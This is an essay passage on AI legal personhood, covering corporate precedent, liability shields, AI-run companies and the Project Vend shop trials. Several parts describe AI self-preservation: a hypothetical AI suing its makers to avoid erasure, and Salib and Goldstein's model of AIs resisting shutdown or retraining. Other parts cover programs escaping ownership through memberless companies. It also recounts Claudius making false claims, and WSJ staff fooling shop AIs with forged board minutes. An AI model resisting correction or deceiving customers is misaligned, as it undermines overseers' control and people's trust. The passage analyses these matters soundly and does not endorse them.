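From *Deveaux* to *Hobby Lobby*, the Supreme Court repeatedly protected companies for the sake of the people in them. If corporate rights derive from the rights of those people, the precedent gives no basis for granting rights to an AI with nobody behind it. Chesterman draws a related distinction about responsibility. He calls corporations "aggregations of humans", whose decisions an investigator can ultimately trace to human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI is an artefact whose actions even its makers may not understand.

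How much this matters depends on the kind of AI. According to Lee, Boyle distinguishes "sock-puppet AI", which a company uses as its tool, from "unruly AI", which demands independence. A sock-puppet AI has people behind it, and its owners could argue that restricting the AI's advertising restricts theirs, much as Hobby Lobby's owners argued about religion. The derived-rights cases give them a ready-made argument, and Boyle's fear of artificial voices with large budgets is reasonable in this case.

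Hal, an unruly machine, has broken with his makers and is suing them, so he cannot borrow their rights. He could still rely on *Bellotti*, since an audience might value what he has to say whoever he is, but that would protect his speech for his listeners' benefit and would not stop his makers from erasing him. To stop them, he would need to convince a court that he matters in himself, which is the empathy route. The corporate precedent therefore gives the least help to machines in conflict with their makers, though they would most need rights of their own.

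Boyle concedes much of this. In his 2011 essay, he shared the scepticism of Justices Black and Douglas about corporations' rights under the Fourteenth Amendment, and he has never argued that courts ought to do for AI what they did for companies. The objection weakens the inference that AI would be legally entitled to the same rights, but not his forecast that lawyers will claim them for AI.

### A shield for the makers

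Other critics worry mainly that AI personhood could let the makers of AI avoid responsibility. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that a legislature could make a purely synthetic entity a legal person but should not. People could use such an entity to shield themselves from legal claims, and if the entity itself violated someone's rights, the victim might have no effective way to hold it to account. They judged that these dangers outweighed any moral interest that AI personhood might protect.

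Chesterman applies their argument to self-driving cars. If the car were a legal person, the manufacturer could tell a victim to collect from the car, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. He adds that commerce does not need AI persons. American law already recognises contracts that software makes for its users and treats the software as an extension of them, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. He prefers strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security.

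He also mentions the *peculium*, a device that some scholars have borrowed from Roman law. A Roman slave was not a legal person but could trade with a fund set aside by the master, and creditors could generally claim from the master up to the fund's value. A legal system can therefore cap liability without creating a person, although a rule that grew out of slavery is an uncomfortable model for anyone who suspects that AI might one day have interests of its own.

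Lee fears that AI personhood would likely be a "perfect legal shield", because the difficulty of understanding AI would become a defence. After an accident, the developer could blame the independent decision of an entity that nobody can control or understand. Large technology companies could then hide their liability behind the machine while using it to enlarge their political voice.

"Perfect" is too strong, because a legislature could require the AI to carry enough insurance and courts could pierce the veil. Boyle himself says lawmakers would have to settle questions of limited liability and veil-piercing at the outset. Still, Lee has identified the feature of the corporate precedent most likely to appeal to business. Investors valued the corporation partly because it protected them from its debts, and developers would have the same reason to lobby for AI personhood. Lee's objection is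 a good argument against granting that status, but it also supports Boyle's forecast that someone will seek it on grounds of convenience.

### Arguments for going further

The European Parliament's 2020 answer works as long as somebody can be held liable. Leibo and colleagues describe an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. Volunteers around the world contributed to its open-source code, so no single developer is an obvious defendant either. If the AI then causes harm, there may be nobody to hold liable. Leibo and colleagues suggest treating it like a ship in maritime law, so that a court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

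This is the most persuasive practical case for some form of personhood, because insurance and product liability both depend on a human or a company to pay. But unlike a ship in harbour, a program may have copies in several countries. Leibo and colleagues recognise the need for what they call addressability, a stable identity through which people can find an AI and hold it to its obligations. They propose registration with a trusted authority or a cryptographic address. The developers of the AIs most likely to end up ownerless may be the least inclined to comply, so the scheme would probably need server companies and banks to turn away unregistered systems.

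Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein reach a broader conclusion in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They consider capable AIs whose goals conflict with human goals. People would have reason to switch off or retrain such an AI, and the AI would have reason to resist before they could. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

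Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue over injuries. An AI that could sell its work and keep the proceeds would have something to lose from a conflict, and so would its customers. Each small bargain would make the next more valuable, until both sides gained more from continued trade than from striking first. The rights have to be enforceable, since an AI would have no reason to work for a payment that its owner could take back.

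Like the argument for corporate personhood, this one rests on usefulness and doesn't require anyone to decide whether the AI is conscious. It works only if the AI's goals require things it can buy and people still have something it would find worth trading for. It also requires far more than Boyle's "someone to sue", because Salib and Goldstein's AI must be able to sue its own maker and win. The driving system needed only to be a defendant, and its owner could have kept control of everything else.

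## Whether an AI could act through a company

An AI may not need to be a legal person if it can direct a company that is one. A company can act only on decisions that someone or something else makes, and its managers are free to follow a computer's recommendations. *Legal Personhood*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, calls this route "legal personhood by proxy".

### Boyle's sock puppet

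Boyle discusses the idea briefly at the end of his second chapter. He thinks it is easier and more likely than a formal grant of personhood, because no legislature has to act. Human directors still sit on the board and sign the documents, and the people who run the company need only a private understanding that the AI makes the decisions. Boyle calls this the "sock-puppet corporate form", in which the company is the sock and the AI is the puppet master. Lee reverses the image when he describes sock-puppet AI as a corporate tool.

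Boyle expects managers to give up control partly because they won't understand the machine's advice. If a strategy beats the competition and nobody can tell which part of it matters, managers have to adopt all of it. High-speed share trading already works this way, since the opportunities vanish before a human could assess them. In other areas of business, Boyle expects the change to be slow and uneven. Executives who let a machine decide will find it harder to justify their share options and private jets, and he doubts market pressure will quickly overcome their resistance. Still, the "one firm prediction in the book" is that people will delegate more and more decisions to computers, including whether to sue and perhaps whether to lobby.

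The result would be "AI personhood in all but name", although the directors would remain legally responsible and could overrule the machine. Boyle thinks the arrangement would fail if regulators insisted on a special legal form for AI because an ordinary company hid too many decisions and assets from them, or if the AI refused to do its job. The Leonardo review of *The Line* notes that he spends little time on why an AI-controlled company might be a problem. Other legal scholars had already examined that question, and some had considered companies with no human directors or owners.

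### Bayern's memberless company

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, pointed out that Bitcoin lets a program receive and spend funds without a bank account in anybody's name. The program still could not own land or enforce a contract. Bayern's solution was the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of business whose owners, called members, can organise it largely as they like through a contract, the operating agreement.

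A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company must act as a particular program directs, transfers some money or property to the company, and then resigns. The company now has no human or corporate owner, but it is still registered with the state and bound by its operating agreement.

The plan relies on the flexibility of LLC law. Delaware, where many large American businesses are registered, requires the directors of a corporation to be natural persons. An LLC does not need a board, and Robert Rhee notes in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that a company may manage a firm that is not a corporation. Bayern's plan does not require the program to be called a manager. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, which first appeared in 2015, he argues that an agreement can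 give legal effect to whatever state a program is in. If the operating agreement requires the company to buy a server whenever the program displays a certain result, that result becomes the company's decision to buy.

If the program sold online storage, the company could own the servers, rent a building, hire an engineer and sue a customer who did not pay. It could even own the copyright in the program that directs it.

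The program itself would gain no rights. It would be one of the company's assets, and a court could order the company to sell it or switch it off to satisfy a judgment. But the arrangement could protect it indirectly, because nobody outside a memberless company would have an owner's right to delete the company's software. Hal's makers could threaten to erase him because they owned him. Constitutional rights would be harder to obtain, because the company would have no members from whom to derive them.

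### When the last member leaves

Bayern's plan depends on the company surviving after the founder resigns. Many states have based their LLC laws on the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute of 2006. Under its default rule, a company dissolves after ninety consecutive days without a member and must then wind up its business, paying its debts and distributing what remains. Bayern argues that the founder can remove the ninety-day rule in the operating agreement, because it is not on the act's list of provisions that an agreement may not change.

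Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, replies that the statutes do not allow a company to continue indefinitely in this way and that courts would not accept it. The ordinary purpose of the ninety-day rule supports him, since it gives heirs time to take over a small business before it collapses when its sole owner dies. A judge could reasonably conclude that legislators who let founders adjust this period did not intend to let them do without owners. The model act also defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it would be odd for one to govern a company with no members.

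Delaware's statute gives Bayern's argument less support. A Delaware LLC with no members dissolves unless a replacement joins within ninety days or another period set in the LLC's agreement. A founder could try setting a period of several centuries, but a court would easily recognize that as an attempt to avoid the requirement to have members.

As a fallback, Bayern suggests that two companies could each become the sole member of the other, so that both have an owner and no human owns either. This fits the wording of the statutes better than a memberless company does, though a judge who disliked the memberless company would probably dislike this design for the same reason. Scherer's prediction about the courts seems more likely to be right than Bayern's, at least once such a company has injured somebody and has no money left. Until then, there may be no lawsuit that requires a judge to decide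 whether the company still exists.

### Competition for registrations

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, accepted Bayern's legal argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) uses the title phrase to mean legal entities that no human controls. He expects them to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over businesses run by people. A program could use a company's legal identity to trade and accumulate money without revealing that it was a program.

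LoPucki argues that competition between governments would defeat attempts to stop algorithms from controlling companies. American states earn fees and taxes from the companies they register, so each has a reason to offer rules that founders like. A business can register in one state and operate in another, and courts generally apply the law of the state of registration to its internal organisation. If Ohio banned algorithmic control, a company could move its registration to a state that allowed it. LoPucki adds that a large majority of company types in most countries permit control by an algorithm, so founders could also register abroad.

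State officials would also struggle to identify the companies they wanted to ban. According to *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a founder can register an LLC in Delaware or Wyoming without disclosing who owns it. Congress had passed a law requiring many companies to report their owners to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. LoPucki's point about secrecy is therefore as strong as when he made it.

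LoPucki was less careful about the state of the debate. In a 2018 newspaper article, he wrote that the consensus among legal scholars was that anyone could put an algorithm in control of a corporation without breaking the law. But Scherer's article appeared the same year, and Delaware requires human directors, which prevents an algorithm from openly controlling a corporation there. LoPucki's argument about competition also assumes that some state would want these registrations enough to accept the scandal when one of the companies committed a serious crime. That is plausible for a small state that depends on registration fees, but the software-run organisations that states have competed for so far still have members.

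### What the state bans reach

Several state legislatures have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its general legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The Utah law also covers bodies of water, land, plants and the weather.

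None of these three laws clearly applies to a company that an AI directs. The company is the legal person, and the AI remains a thing that influences it. A court in Utah might decide that enforcing the contracts of a company with no members amounted to recognising the program behind it as a legal person, but that would be a bold reading because a registered company had signed the contracts.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities" and excluding them from the definition of a person. The bill's text, as introduced in the Ohio General Assembly, would also bar them from serving as officers or directors of a company, and the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's analysis for legislators lists managers among the prohibited posts too. According to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page, the bill was still in a House committee in April 2026. It will lapse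 if it has not passed by the end of the legislature's two-year session in December. A bill before the Missouri House, HB 1769, contains the same bar and extends it to any "similar role" in a company or partnership.

These bills would prevent a company from openly appointing an AI as its manager. Their effect on Bayern's design is less certain, because his program holds no post and the company is only required to follow its output. A judge could rely on the phrase "similar role" in Missouri's bill to apply it to that design. Neither bill would affect Boyle's sock puppet, in which human beings hold every office and do what the machine recommends. To stop that, legislators would have to regulate how directors make decisions, and it would be very hard to distinguish taking a computer's advice from obeying it.

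### Organisations run partly by software

Wyoming has gone furthest in adapting company law to software. In 2021 it let a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, register as an LLC. Members of a DAO typically pool money and vote on how to use it, and programs on a blockchain, a record shared across many computers, carry out the results automatically. The founders must identify the company as a DAO in its articles of organisation. As first passed, the law let them choose to have an algorithm manage the company instead of its members, as long as somebody could update the code.

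A second Wyoming law, passed in 2024, created a nonprofit version that needs at least a hundred members. Limited liability is one of its main attractions. Neither law makes a program a legal person, and the second is almost the reverse of Bayern's plan because it requires many members. Utah, which refuses personhood to AI, has its own DAO statute and so already recognises organisations that programs help to run.

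Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a student law clinic that studied whether it could create and represent an autonomous AI, using Wyoming's statutes as a test case. A post for the European Corporate Governance Institute suggests matching an organisation's rights to its degree of autonomy. A corporation that merely uses AI would keep its present status, while an organisation with almost no human involvement might be able to buy insurance and answer lawsuits but have no other rights.

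### An AI in charge of a shop

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, put an AI in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The AI, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that they named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while Andon Labs employees filled the shelves. Anthropic published the results that June as *Project Vend*.

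The shop began with about $1,000 and ended the month with less than $800. Claudius bought metal cubes that customers had asked for as a joke and sold them at a loss. It gave discounts to almost anyone who wanted one, and when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon.

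Claudius was neither a company nor an officer of one. Its email tool could not reach real suppliers, and Andon Labs secretly posed as the wholesaler, so people made any purchases from outside businesses. If a customer had fallen ill after eating something from the refrigerator, the possible defendants would have been Andon Labs and Anthropic.

The companies later used newer models and added a second AI as chief executive. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that the shop had mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. The two AIs still favored agreeing a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, until someone told them that a 1958 federal law bans trading onion futures.

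The same month, Joanna Stern described a trial in the offices of *The Wall Street Journal*, where the shop ended more than $1,000 in the red. One of her colleagues gave the AIs a forged document stating that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation devoted to fun, along with minutes of an invented board meeting that suspended the chief executive's authority. The AIs accepted both, and Claudius gave the shop's goods away. These trials used 2025 models, and a more capable AI might be harder to fool. But a business partner would still need a reliable way to tell which person or AI had authority to act for a company run by AIs.

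### A company that AIs run and people own

Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, to address this problem. It would be a legal person like any other company. AIs would run it, but identifiable human beings would have to own it, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was recorded in a public register. Two of the group, Salib and Goldstein, had earlier argued for giving AIs enforceable rights directly.

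A secret digital key would replace the chain of authority from shareholders to directors to employees. The owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could issue more limited permissions to other AIs. One might be allowed to inspect a home network but not change it, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check the permission before accepting an instruction, and investigators could later trace the instruction back to the company and its owner, so nobody would have to decide whether two copies of a program were the same AI.

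The proposal would close the gap that troubled LoPucki, because every A-corp would have a known owner. The owner would normally have limited liability, partly to encourage people to use the form, although the authors would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed. They also expect that voluntary use will not be enough, because someone planning a fraud could use an unregistered agent, and that legislators may eventually have to require people to deploy capable AI agents through A-corps.

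Digital keys would have made the forged minutes at the *Journal* ineffective, since a document without a valid signature could not change anyone's authority. But they would not have stopped Claudius from giving discounts to everyone who asked. An AI with a valid key can still make a bad deal, and under the proposal the company could not get out of it by arguing that the AI had exceeded its authority.
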